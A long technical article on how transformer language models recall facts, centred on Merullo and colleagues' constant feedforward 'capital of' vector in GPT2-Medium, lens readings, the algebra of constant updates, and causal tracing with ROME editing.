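The late layers also keep reordering the words below the top one. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extends saturation from first place to second place, third place and so on. In GPT-2 XL, on 60,000 tokens of news text, first place tends to settle first, then second, then third. A simple classifier identified which place was being settled from a layer's vector with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

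They then ran the same experiment on a GPT-2 XL with random weights, which stores no facts. Its top four words also settled in order of rank, and the classifier reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A plausible reason is that the highest scores lie further apart than the lower ones, so small late additions disturb the lower places more. A stable top word at the end of the network does not show that a fact has been recalled. Saturation accurately describes the readings, but these models do not stop computing their answer.

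### How much of the pattern comes from the reading

The layer at which a stage appears to begin depends on the lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". The relevant steps appeared only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens, which showed a feedforward unit promoting "worst" at layer 3 and a unit at layer 5 that decoded to "opposite". In the Poland example, a six-layer shift would be enough to change where argument formation appears to start and how much "nonsense" comes before it.

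The layer where the switch happens also depends on the prompt, the answer and the model. For capitals in GPT2-Medium, Lv and colleagues found it at layer 15, four layers earlier than in the Poland example. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that one-token answers to factual questions first appear near layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, both of which have 32 layers. For answers of several tokens, the first token appears near layer 25. Two thirds of the way through the model is therefore at best a rough average.

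The layer where the capital overtakes the country is also not always the layer that applies the function. In GPT-2 large, the capital edges past the country at layer 22, but the two stay close until layer 27, where the country drops and b is most closely aligned with the difference. Lv and colleagues place function application at layer 27. In OPT-1.3B, a 2022 model given the prompt "the capital of England is", the b of layer 20 pointed from "England" towards "not", as in "the capital of England is not", with a similarity of 0.778, and hardly towards "London" (0.1). A plot of ranks doesn't distinguish a layer that turns "England" into "London" from one that only weakens "England".

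Other studies that use the terms "function" and "argument" find them in other parts of the model. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) read the last position of Mistral-7B-Instruct at four layers. Layer 2 gave meaningless tokens, layers 7 and 16 gave some words related to the relation, and layer 27 gave the correct answer. The subject's name did not appear at any of these layers, though it could have appeared and disappeared between layers 16 and 27 without being detected. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) places the "function body" in layers 0 to 10 at the tokens that name the relation, and the "argument" in layers 0 to 14 at the subject's tokens. Only the return value is at the last position, from layer 15 on. Its functions are therefore not the feedforward updates that Merullo and colleagues describe.

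However, several results are hard to explain as artifacts of the lens. With the same lens and model, the subject appears for capitals but not for languages, and it stops appearing when the prompt already contains the capital. The head replacements in GPT-2 small rely only on the final score, not on reading intermediate vectors, and they show that country information arriving at the last position matters to the answer.

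Gupta and colleagues compared lens readings with interventions more directly, though on multiple-choice and sentiment questions instead of capitals. They used the tuned lens to predict the layer at which a model moves from collecting the possible answers to choosing among them, and checked this against the layer at which patching in a vector from another task changes the kind of answer. The two layers agreed in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B, the newest of the four, where "neutral" ranked near the top although it was not one of the options. Stages found with a lens can therefore match those found by intervention, but one cannot assume that they will in a new model.

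For the capitals, the matching experiment would replace "Poland" with "China" in the stream at layer 18 and check whether "Beijing" results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a suitable operation, which measures a vector's components along two words' directions, swaps them and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Merullo and colleagues intervened on the feedforward output, the other term in the sum.

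## The constant update and the test of moving it to another prompt

In the one-shot prompt about Poland, the feedforward part of layer 19 changes GPT2-Medium's reading from "Poland" to "Warsaw". If x̃₁₉ is the stream before that step and o₁₉ is the feedforward output, the step is

x₁₉ = x̃₁₉ + o₁₉

The layer computes o₁₉ from x̃₁₉, so the output could depend on Poland, on the worked example or on the wording of the question. Merullo and colleagues claim that this vector, which they call o_city, is "not specific to context or argument", so it should work for any country in any text.

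### What would refute the claim

In slides for a talk, Pavlick (2024) contrasts two ways a model could get the answer right. It might rely on word associations, because "Warsaw" often appears near "Poland" and "capital of". Or it might infer a function from the worked example, which pairs France with Paris, and apply it to Poland. If the update at layer 19 came from word associations, it would be specific to Warsaw, and moving it to a prompt about China should make "Warsaw" more likely instead of "Beijing".

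Other results would also count against the claim. If the vector worked only in prompts about capitals, the rest of the prompt would be supplying the relation. If it raised "Shanghai" as much as "Beijing", it would mean something like "city" and not "capital of". And if any vector of the same length worked equally well, its direction wouldn't matter.

The added vector is the same for every country, so it can't determine which capital the model outputs. The claim therefore also requires that a stream representing a country already gives the right capital a higher score than other capitals.

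A portable vector is not necessarily constant. The vector is portable if the one from the Poland prompt also works for China. It is constant if the model computes nearly the same vector itself when asked about China. Moving a vector between prompts tests only whether it is portable. Testing whether it is constant would require collecting the output of layer 19 for many countries and measuring how much it varies. The 2023 paper reports no such measurement. The closest evidence is the shared vector b that Lv and colleagues fitted across their GPT-2 small prompts.

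### Moving the vector into a nonsense prompt

Merullo and colleagues first ran GPT2-Medium on the Poland prompt and saved the output of the feedforward part of layer 19. They then wrote prompts that have nothing to do with capitals. Each one repeats three random words followed by a country, and stops just before the country would come again:

table mug free China table mug free China table mug free

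The obvious next word is "China", so "China" ranks first when the residual stream at the last position is decoded into words. Nothing in the text suggests that the next word should be a capital city.

As the model processed this prompt, the researchers discarded the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23, the last six layers, and put o_city in place of each one. The attention heads in those layers ran as usual. The vector that reaches the unembedding is then

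final vector = x₁₇ + attention outputs of layers 18 to 23 + 6 × o_city

where x₁₇ is the stream after layer 17. In the China example, "Beijing" rose all the way to first place.

They built vectors for the other two tasks in the same way. The uppercasing vector comes from a prompt where the model turns "brown" into "Brown", and the past-tense vector from one where it turns "abolish" into "abolished". They tested the three vectors on words from the original tasks and on other kinds of words: US states for the capitals vector, 100 words that aren't colours for the uppercasing vector, and 128 irregular verbs for the past-tense vector. The irregular verbs are a hard test because a vector taken from "abolished" might only favour words ending in "-ed".

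### How often it worked

The correct word moved up in all of these groups. The table gives its approximate rank in the last layer's word list and the share of cases in which the vector had no real effect.

| Words in the prompt | Vector taken from | Place without the vector | Place with the vector | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories | Poland → Warsaw | 10th | 3rd | 37% |
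| US states | Poland → Warsaw | 17th | 4th | 20% |
| Regular verbs | abolish → abolished | 7th | 3rd | 19% |
| Irregular verbs | abolish → abolished | 6th | 3rd | 22% |

The uppercasing vector was the most reliable. The capitalised word started in about 5th place and almost always rose, and only 4% of colour words and 5% of other words showed no real effect. With the vectors added, the right word came first for 21.3% of world capitals, 53.5% of uppercasing prompts and 7.8% of past-tense prompts.

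The places in the table come from average reciprocal ranks, not average ranks: Merullo and colleagues described an average reciprocal rank of about 0.33 as "3rd". If one country out of ten had its capital in first place and the other nine had theirs in thousandth place, the average would be about 0.1, or "10th". For world capitals, the 21.3% in first place contribute 0.213 to the average. The remaining countries average about 0.15, as if their capitals were in 6th or 7th place. For the past tense, very few of the right forms came first, but the rest average about 0.28, which suggests that many of them ranked just below first.

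The nonsense prompt makes it hard for "Beijing" to rank first, because the repeating pattern favours "China" as the next word. When the vector had no real effect, the top word was usually still the country. For "Beijing" to rank first, the vector must both carry the relation and outweigh the model's tendency to continue the pattern. The rise in rank is therefore better evidence of whether the vector carries the relation.

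Even without the added vector, "Beijing" and the other capitals ranked roughly 10th out of about 50,000 tokens in prompts that never mention capitals. A residual stream that represents a country already gives that country's capital a high score, so the vector only has to raise the capital above a few competitors.

Merullo and colleagues think that so many capitals failed to respond because GPT2-Medium only weakly associates some less frequently mentioned countries with their capitals. That is plausible, since their list includes small territories and the vector failed less often on US states. But they do not report whether the vector failed on the same countries that the model gets wrong when asked directly.

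Sometimes the vector promoted the wrong city. For Armenia, the model's top word was "Vienna". This fits the idea that the vector supplies the kind of answer, a capital city, and the residual stream supplies the country. It fits equally well with a vector that favours well-known cities.

Some failures come from the way GPT-2 splits words into tokens. "purple" is one token, but "Purple" is two, "Pur" and "ple", so the uppercasing vector would have to turn "purple" into "Pur", a fragment that begins many other words. The researchers compared 100 words whose capitalised form is a single token with 100 whose capitalised form is split. After the intervention, the right token was less probable for the split words. Since GPT-2 tends to split rare words, this may also have worsened the results for the capitals of small countries.

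### One layer or six

Merullo and colleagues chose layers 18 to 23 because replacing that range gave good results. When they replaced one feedforward output at a time, the right word rose by about the same amount for each of the six layers, but not to first place. They conclude that the model makes several similar updates in a row, each moving the stream slightly towards the answer.

The equal gains are weak evidence that each of the six layers normally adds something like o_city. The final vector is a sum, so o_city adds the same amount to the score of "Beijing" whether it enters at layer 18 or at layer 23, unless the layers in between react to it. Equal gains therefore suggest that the later layers mostly do not react to it. A better check would be to record the actual outputs of layers 18 to 23 on the Poland prompt and see whether they point in similar directions.

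Using all six layers also makes the push much stronger, because the intervention adds the vector six times, while layer 19 added it once in the Poland prompt. One copy was enough there because the score of "Warsaw" had been climbing for several layers. The nonsense prompt produces no such rise, and the attention heads may still be adding to the score of "China". So the experiment shows that the vector points in a useful direction, but it tests the vector at a strength that GPT2-Medium may never use.

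The intervention also deletes six feedforward outputs, a quarter of the model's total, including those of the last layers. The last layers' outputs can lower the score of the right answer, as they do in GPT-2 small, so deleting them might help "Beijing", which already ranked near the top, even without an added vector. A run that deletes the six outputs and adds nothing would show how much of the gain comes from the deletion, but the paper has no such run for the nonsense prompts.

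### Adding and subtracting the uppercasing vector

Merullo and colleagues did compare deletion with replacement for uppercasing, using the questions about coloured objects. When the worked example ends in a capitalised word such as "Silver", the intact GPT2-Medium answers 41% of the questions correctly. Deleting the feedforward outputs in the top third of the network lowers this to 4.5%. Replacing those outputs with the uppercasing vector instead gives 29.5%, or 72% of the intact model's score. Both modified models lack the same feedforward outputs, so the gain of 25 percentage points comes from the vector.

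Subtracting the vector instead of adding it reduced accuracy to 0%. This is the best-controlled result in the paper because the added and subtracted vectors differ only in sign, so the vector's direction matters, not just the size of the disturbance.

According to Merullo and colleagues, subtracting the vector also turns capitalised words into lowercase ones. This follows from the arithmetic, because if o raises the score of "Brown" and lowers that of "brown", then −o does the opposite. But the accuracy figures support the claim only indirectly, since accuracy would be 0% whether the model answered "brown" every time or answered with nonsense. A fairer test uses prompts whose worked example ends in lowercase "silver", so that "brown" is the right answer. On these prompts, subtracting the vector lowered accuracy, but less than adding it did, as expected if subtraction favours lowercase. The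 researchers suggest that both versions of the vector interfere because the model doesn't need its late feedforward layers for these prompts, but they did not test this explanation.

They report subtraction only for letter case. The corresponding test for capitals would subtract o_city from a residual stream that represents Warsaw and check whether "Poland" rises in the model's predictions.

### Answering without a worked example

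The vector can also change how the model answers a question. Without a worked example, GPT2-Medium tends to begin a full sentence, so it scores 5.6% on world capitals. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the feedforward outputs of layers 19 to 23 with o_city, the score rose to 33.0%. For past tenses, where the model does about as well without an example as with one, the gain was only about 4.2%.

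This experiment is weaker evidence about the relation than the nonsense prompts are, because the question already contains the words "capital of". The model lacks the format, an answer that consists of the city alone. In the Poland prompt without an example, the country already ranks first when the vector is added. Replacing the last layer's output also removes one likely cause of the final switch back to "The". Again, there is no run that deletes the outputs without adding the vector.

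The researchers suggest that a developer could use such vectors to limit a model to one type of output and save computation, because the replaced layers would no longer have to run. The drawback is that the model would use the same fixed vector whatever the user asked.

### The missing controls

For the nonsense prompts, Merullo and colleagues compared each transplant only with the unmodified run. They did not try a random vector or a generic "city" vector.

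A random-vector control is easy to run. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) used one for a different kind of vector, taken from language models and added to models that also process images. At each layer where the researchers added a vector, they also tried a random vector scaled to the same length, with all other settings unchanged. Across six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL scored 66.6 on average without a vector, 68.3 with the real vectors and 66.4 with the random ones. For InternVL2.5, the scores were 67.8, 69.0 and 66.1. The gains from the real vectors were small, and without the control it would have been hard to tell whether they came from the vectors' direction.

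A random vector would be unlikely to reproduce the results on capitals. In GPT2-Medium's 1,024 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with any given direction, and the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. Across many countries, it should therefore push the right capital down about as often as up. This control would mainly be useful for measuring the effect of deleting six feedforward outputs.

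The "city" vector is a more serious rival explanation. If o_city raised the scores of all cities equally, the top city in a stream that represents France would be Paris, because France is associated with Paris more than with any other city. The transplant would succeed even though the vector contained nothing about capitals. One could test this with countries whose best-known city isn't the capital, such as Australia or Turkey, by checking whether o_city raises "Canberra" more than "Sydney". One could also take a vector from a prompt that asks for any city in Poland and see whether it works as well as o_city.

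The US states come close to such a test, because many state capitals are smaller than the state's largest city. The capital of Illinois, for example, is Springfield, though Chicago is far better known. The state capitals rose from about 17th to 4th place, which is encouraging, but the paper reports only the rank of the right answer, so "Chicago" might have risen just as much and stayed ahead.

As another easy control, the researchers could have inserted the uppercasing vector, which they already had, into the prompts about countries. If the capitals had risen then too, the effect would have depended little on the "capital of" relation.

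Each vector comes from a single prompt, and Merullo and colleagues list the prompt and the layers among the settings a researcher has to choose for each model. They concentrated on GPT2-Medium because finding good settings took manual work. They don't report how vectors from other prompts performed, such as one taken as the model turned France into Paris. A single vector that works on many countries shows that such vectors exist, and it would be surprising if the Poland prompt were the only source of one. But it doesn't show whether most countries' vectors would work or only a few.

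### GPT-J and newer models

Merullo and colleagues repeated the transplants on GPT-J with vectors from the same three prompts. Uppercasing worked about as well as in GPT2-Medium, but the past-tense and capitals vectors had weaker effects. For capitals, the graphed mean reciprocal rank is never above 0.12, compared with about 0.33 for GPT2-Medium after the intervention. The researchers call the GPT-J effect "very weakly positive".

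The paper gives two possible explanations. GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way than GPT2-Medium, or the experiments may have used the wrong layers or prompts for GPT-J. If the first explanation is right, the capitals vector is partly a peculiarity of one small model. The paper doesn't include a search over GPT-J's layers and prompts that could show which explanation is right. Uppercasing is also the easiest of the three tasks to explain with one vector, because only the first letter of the word changes.

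Merullo and colleagues published the paper at NAACL in June 2024. No one appears to have published the same test, which moves a feedforward output from one prompt into an unrelated one, on a model released between 2024 and 2026. Several later studies support parts of the paper's account without repeating the test. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the work of Lv and colleagues as extending the analysis to prompts without examples, but Lv and colleagues did not run this test.

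Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, extracted the o vector again from the same model, GPT2-Medium. They plotted the layer-22 vectors for countries, capitals and o, and found that country plus o comes close to capital. They found the same pattern in a second task, which links symbolic creatures to the countries they stand for. The plots show only two or three of the 1,024 dimensions, with one axis lined up with the o vector, so they could hide large differences in the other dimensions. Bu and colleagues limit the claim to some factual tasks with single-token answers.

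Other work has studied newer models but used different vectors. The vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* carry a task into new prompts, but they come from attention heads. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) used linear regression to predict the internal vector of an answer from those of the question and of the separator tokens around it. R², which is 0 when the fit is no better than guessing the average and 1 when it is perfect, was close to 1 with the correct answers and close to 0 when the researchers shuffled them. The values near 1 are averages of the three best fits across all layers and 30 components, but R² for the shuffled answers stayed close to 0 under the same selection. This is good evidence that a simple sum relates questions to answers inside these models, but the sum doesn't have to come from a feedforward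 layer.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) found that in Llama 2 7B, adding a difference such as Athens minus Greece to another country's vector can turn it into the vector for that country's capital. They speculate that these differences "may be the very same vectors" as the feedforward outputs in GPT2-Medium. They computed the differences from Llama 2's internal vectors for the country and city names, and did not move any feedforward outputs between prompts.

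## How one constant vector can give each subject a different answer

Adding the same vector in prompts about Poland and China can make "Warsaw" the top-scoring word in the first and "Beijing" in the second, even though the vector alone can't determine which capital is correct. This works because addition keeps what was already in the residual stream, and the model's answer depends only on which word scores highest.

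### What the sum requires

Let x be the stream before the update, o the update, and u_w the unembedding row of a word w. After the update,

score of w = u_w · x + u_w · o

If o is constant, the second term gives each word a bonus or penalty that is the same in every prompt. Only the first term depends on the country.

In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues put this in terms of probabilities. They considered a single neuron's contribution, but the step is the same for a whole layer. Because softmax is exponential, the sum becomes a product:

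probability of w ∝ e^(u_w · x) × e^(u_w · o)

The update therefore multiplies each word's weight by a fixed factor. If o adds 2 to the scores of both "Warsaw" and "Beijing", both weights grow by a factor of about 7.4 and the ratio between them stays the same.

The gap between the two capitals is

(u_Warsaw − u_Beijing) · x + (u_Warsaw − u_Beijing) · o

The second term is again the same in every prompt. If it is zero, the choice between the capitals depends only on x. If it is 0.5, o favours Warsaw by that amount, so in a prompt about China x has to favour Beijing by more than 0.5 for Beijing to score higher.

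The correct capital must also outscore the country's own name. When the stream reads as "Poland", x by definition scores "Poland" above "Warsaw", so o has to reverse that order. It does so by raising capitals relative to countries, but x must already favour the right capital over the others.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's vectors have only three entries, for type, Poland and China. The type entry is −1 for countries and 1 for capitals. The stream is (−1, 2, 0) in the Poland prompt and (−1, 0, 2) in the China prompt, and o is (2, 0, 0) in both.

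| Word | Unembedding row | Poland prompt, before o | Poland prompt, after o | China prompt, before o | China prompt, after o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | (−1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Warsaw | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| China | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Beijing | (1, 0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Adding the vector o raises the probability of "Warsaw" from about 10% to 78% in the Poland prompt, and does the same for "Beijing" in the China prompt. The vector has zeros on both country axes and adds 2 to the logits of both capitals, so the gap between them doesn't change. In the Poland prompt, the logit for "Warsaw" is already 2 higher than the logit for "Beijing" before o is added, because the unembedding row for "Warsaw" shares a component with the row for "Poland".

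Bu and colleagues plotted a similar geometry for GPT2-Medium, except that countries have only a small component along o, not a negative one. They built a mathematical model on those plots and proved that training can produce this arithmetic in it. In the model, a question word has 0.1 on the task axis and its answer has 1. If the row for "Poland" in the example is (0, 1, 0) instead, its score stays at 2 while "Warsaw" climbs from 1 to 3 and still overtakes it. Most displaced words in GPT-2 also lose first place because others overtake them.

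The toy model can also fail in the two ways that Merullo and colleagues observed. Most often, their vector had no real effect and the country remained the top prediction. This happens in the example if the stream represents Poland three times as strongly, as (−3, 6, 0). "Poland" then starts with a score of 9 and "Warsaw" with 3. Adding o once changes the scores to 7 and 5, so "Poland" still leads. Adding it again changes them to 5 and 7. Several layers that push in the same direction could therefore change the answer when one layer could not.

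The other failure was a wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Suppose o keeps a trace of the prompt it came from and is (2, 0.5, 0). If the stream represents China only weakly, as (−1, 0, 0.3), "China" is still the top word before the update, but afterwards "Warsaw" has 1.5 and "Beijing" 1.3. Extra copies of o make this worse, because they multiply the bias in o but leave the preference in x unchanged. With six copies, the number Merullo and colleagues used, "Warsaw" beats "Beijing" by 14 to 13 even in the table's China prompt, where one copy gives the right answer. Adding a larger multiple of o helps with the first failure but makes the second more likely, so the best multiple may differ between countries.

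The example assumes that x favours the right capital, as it roughly did in the nonsense prompts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proposes that such a preference arises because a subject's vector contains the answer to each relation in a part that a linear map can extract. To test this, the researchers trained a separate linear map for each relation on some subjects and tried it on others. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer among all vocabulary words was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films.

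Those figures are far above chance, but the worked example has to meet a stricter condition. The researchers fitted a separate matrix for each relation and read the vector at the subject's last token. Adding a constant vector o involves no fitted matrix, so it works only if the ordinary unembedding, applied at the last position, already ranks Warsaw above the other capitals. One possible source of that ranking is the attention head in GPT-2 small that outputs capitals when it attends to a country's name.

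### Several subjects with one answer

Merullo and colleagues concluded that the mechanism serves only one-to-one relations, partly because static word vectors represent the others poorly. With exact addition, if Argentina + o = Spanish and Mexico + o = Spanish, then Argentina and Mexico must be the same vector. Researchers who store databases of facts as vectors met this problem early. *Knowledge Representation Learning* (2018) illustrates it with TransE, a method that represents each relation as a fixed shift from one entity to another. In its example, TransE gives Barack Obama and George W. Bush identical vectors because they share the other end of a relation.

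A language model doesn't have to land on an exact point, however. It only needs "Spanish" to have the highest score. Change the axes to type, Argentina and Mexico, with languages at 1 on the type axis:

- "Argentina" has the row (−1, 1, 0), "Mexico" has (−1, 0, 1) and "Spanish" has (1, 1, 1).
- The stream (−1, 2, 0) reads as "Argentina", with a score of 3 against 1 for "Spanish". Adding o = (2, 0, 0) gives (1, 2, 0), where "Spanish" has 3 and "Argentina" 1.
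- The stream (−1, 0, 2) reads as "Mexico". Adding the same o gives (1, 0, 2), where "Spanish" again has 3.

The two final streams are still different vectors, but both give "Spanish" the highest score. A language that belongs to neither country, with the row (1, 0, 0), would score 1 in both cases. So the arithmetic allows a constant "language of" vector, and even allows the country to surface before the language, as it does before the capital. If GPT2-Medium handles languages differently, the reason must be what it learned, because a constant vector can handle many-to-one relations under this readout.

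There is some evidence that a fixed shift can do part of this in real models. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) compares three ways of predicting a model's answer from the subject's vector at an earlier layer: a fixed matrix, a fixed shift, and the two combined. For the many-to-one relation between things and their colours, the shift alone gave the same top word as Llama 7B 45% of the time, compared with 19% for the matrix alone and 70% for the combination. A shift that always favoured a common colour would also get some of these right, so part of the 45% may not depend on the subject.

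Word forms gave the opposite result. Across 14 relations such as singular to plural in GPT-J, the matrix alone matched the model 90% of the time and the matrix plus a fixed shift matched it 95%, while the shift alone could not reproduce the answers. This is in some tension with the past-tense vector of Merullo and colleagues, though that vector had only a weak effect in GPT-J.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, had already run a similar comparison on 47 relations in GPT-J. They approximated the path from subject to answer as

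answer vector ≈ W × subject vector + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are fixed for each relation and come from eight examples. This matched the model's top word more than 60% of the time for almost half the relations. Dropping W and keeping only a shift, a variant they based on the work of Merullo and colleagues, was much less accurate.

However, the shift has to do more in both of these studies than in Merullo and colleagues' work. Both studies start from the subject's own token, well before the end of the network, so one vector has to replace everything that later layers do, including the move to the last position. The network adds the o vector late, after attention heads have moved the country to that position. A network could need a matrix for the earlier steps and only a constant vector for the last one.

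### Opposites and other loops

A constant vector cannot represent some relations exactly. "Hot" is the opposite of "cold" and vice versa, so a constant vector o would have to satisfy both hot + o = cold and cold + o = hot. Together these give 2o = 0, so "hot" and "cold" would have the same vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* uses this argument for antonyms, and *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function* (2019) uses it for symmetric relations in TransE.

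This time, reading off the highest score doesn't help. Let d = u_cold − u_hot, so that a stream favours "cold" over "hot" when its dot product with d is positive. Suppose that the stream x₁ reads as "hot" and x₂ as "cold", and that adding o has to swap them:

- For "hot" to become "cold", d · x₁ is negative and d · x₁ + d · o is positive, so d · o must be greater than 0.
- For "cold" to become "hot", d · x₂ is positive and d · x₂ + d · o is negative, so d · o must be less than 0.

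No o satisfies both, whatever the number of dimensions and however the unembedding rows lie.

The same reasoning covers longer loops. *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (2020) shows that exact vector differences cannot represent "the next day of the week", because seven steps lead back to the start. If the answer is the word with the highest score, o would have to raise the score of "Tuesday" more than "Monday", "Wednesday" more than "Tuesday", and so on through the week, and also "Monday" more than "Sunday". This is impossible because o would have to raise the score of "Monday" by more than it raises it.

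The proof assumes that each stream decodes to its subject before the update. If the stream for "hot" already favoured "cold", o would have nothing to reverse. The proof also doesn't apply to the opposites that Merullo and colleagues tested, such as able and unable, because their task runs only from the plain adjective to the "un-" form. Their other eight tasks don't contain a loop either.

The closest test is in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). A task vector is the whole stream at the last position of a prompt with worked examples. The experimenter inserts it at the same place in a prompt that has none. Dong and colleagues mixed a relation and its reverse into one task, so that "a" should give "A" and "B" should give "b". They used Llama 7B, and each prompt used to produce a vector had ten examples.

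| Task | One direction, task vector | Reverse, task vector | Mixed, task vector | Mixed, ten examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73% | 83% |

In the letter task, the task vector usually produced the right letter but couldn't determine its case, as one would expect if it supplied a single fixed push. This result isn't a direct test of the o vector, because a task vector includes everything in the residual stream and passes through later layers.

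Antonyms are the exception, and Dong and colleagues offer an explanation. They argue that a task vector works like a single worked example, which limits the model to a rank-one matrix, whose outputs all lie along one line. They prove that such a matrix can swap two different vectors only if one is the negative of the other, and they treat antonyms as roughly that case. But the proof covers only one pair of words, and one line can't represent both the pair hot and cold and the pair big and small unless something else encodes the topic.

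In a transformer, the residual stream can carry the topic, such as temperature or size. Suppose the axes are polarity, temperature and size, with "hot" at (1, 1, 0), "cold" at (−1, 1, 0), "big" at (1, 0, 1) and "small" at (−1, 0, 1). Let the update be −2 times the stream's polarity entry, along the polarity axis. The stream (1, 2, 0), which decodes to "hot", then becomes (−1, 2, 0), which decodes to "cold". The same rule turns "cold" into "hot" and swaps "big" and "small". The update always lies on one line, but its sign depends on the word. A neuron in a gated feedforward layer could do this, because its value vector is fixed and its coefficient can be positive or negative. A layer that handles opposites this way would still follow a simple rule, but its average output over many prompts could be nearly zero because updates with opposite signs cancel.

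### What normalisation and later layers change

The sum above leaves out layer normalisation. Folding its fixed linear steps into the rows u_w gives, for GPT-2,

score of w = (u_w · x + u_w · o) / s + c_w

where s is the spread of the entries of x + o, and c_w, a fixed number for each word, comes from a learned constant that GPT-2 adds after dividing by s. Dividing every score by the same positive s doesn't change their order, so without c_w the argument about loops would hold exactly. This is the situation in Llama models, whose normalisation adds no constant. In GPT-2 there is a small loophole. If o changes the spread of the "hot" stream and the "cold" stream by different amounts, the constants count for more in one case than in the other and could in principle tip the balance.

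Normalisation has a larger effect on confidence. In the worked example, if the stream is divided by its length as a stand-in for s, "Warsaw" is about 2.4 times as probable as "Beijing" after one copy of o. After six copies the stream is (11, 2, 0), which is five times as long, and the ratio falls to 1.2. "Warsaw" still ranks first, but the country's contribution is smaller relative to the push towards capitals.

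The layers in between normalise their inputs as well, so a longer vector in the same direction changes their output very little. Hernandez and colleagues found that their matrices therefore underestimated how far the answer moves when the subject changes, so they scaled W up by a constant. Xia and Kalita used a factor of 7. These methods estimate the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

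Layers after the update can also react to it. For a vector added partway through the network, the change in a word's score is

u_w · o + the change that o causes in what later layers add

An attention head forms its query from the stream at the last position, so adding o can make a later head attend to a different position, such as the country's name. In the transplants of Merullo and colleagues, where attention kept running, such a head could raise the scores of both "Beijing" and "China". The x in the final sum includes these later contributions.

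The proof about opposites no longer applies once later layers process the added vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* tests one antonym vector, built from attention-head outputs, by adding it at layer 9 of GPT-J's 28. With the vector, the model completed 'The word "x", means' with a correct opposite 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without it. But function vectors had almost no effect when added in the last layers, where little computation remains to act on them. The o vector, by contrast, still worked in GPT2-Medium's last layer.

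## Subject enrichment and attribute extraction by attention heads

Since the added vector is the same for every country, the information linking Poland to Warsaw has to enter the residual stream earlier. Experiments on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) trace much of this information to the last token of the subject's name. Early feedforward layers add many attributes of the subject at that token (subject enrichment). Attention heads then copy the requested attribute to the last position (attribute extraction).

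### Damaging a prompt and repairing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a kind of patching that runs the model three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but put one recorded vector back at one token and one layer. The effect of that vector is

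indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and the restored vector) − P(answer, with noise)

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a vector helped most at the last position in the late layers and at the subject's last token in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model predicts the next word from that position. At the subject's last token, restoring the stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points.

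To separate the effects of a layer's two parts, Meng and colleagues restored only feedforward outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring a single output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the feedforward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. At the prompt's last token, attention mattered more, recovering about 8 points around layer 32.

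Meng and colleagues also restored an early stream vector at the subject while keeping that token's feedforward outputs at their noisy values. The early vector then lost its effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. So the answer depends on what the middle feedforward layers compute from the subject's name. They proposed that each of these layers recalls memorised properties of the subject, that the outputs add up, and that attention heads in the high layers copy the sum to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

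They found a similar pattern in GPT-J, in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and in GPT2-Medium, the model from which Merullo and colleagues extracted the o vector. Individual facts can deviate from this pattern. When the prompt asks who developed Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and the model's prediction of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters hardly depends on "Electric". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many traces of factual prompts lack the expected pattern.

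### Does the traced location say where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts with a method they call ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes W₂, the matrix whose columns are a feedforward layer's value vectors. Let m be the list of neuron coefficients that the layer computes at the subject's last token, and v the output that would make the model give a new answer. ROME sets

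new W₂ = W₂ + Λ(C⁻¹m)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − W₂m) / (mᵀC⁻¹m)

Multiplying the new matrix by m gives exactly v. The matrix C records which coefficient patterns are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other subjects small. An optimiser chooses v to make the new answer likely while leaving the model's general description of the subject unchanged.

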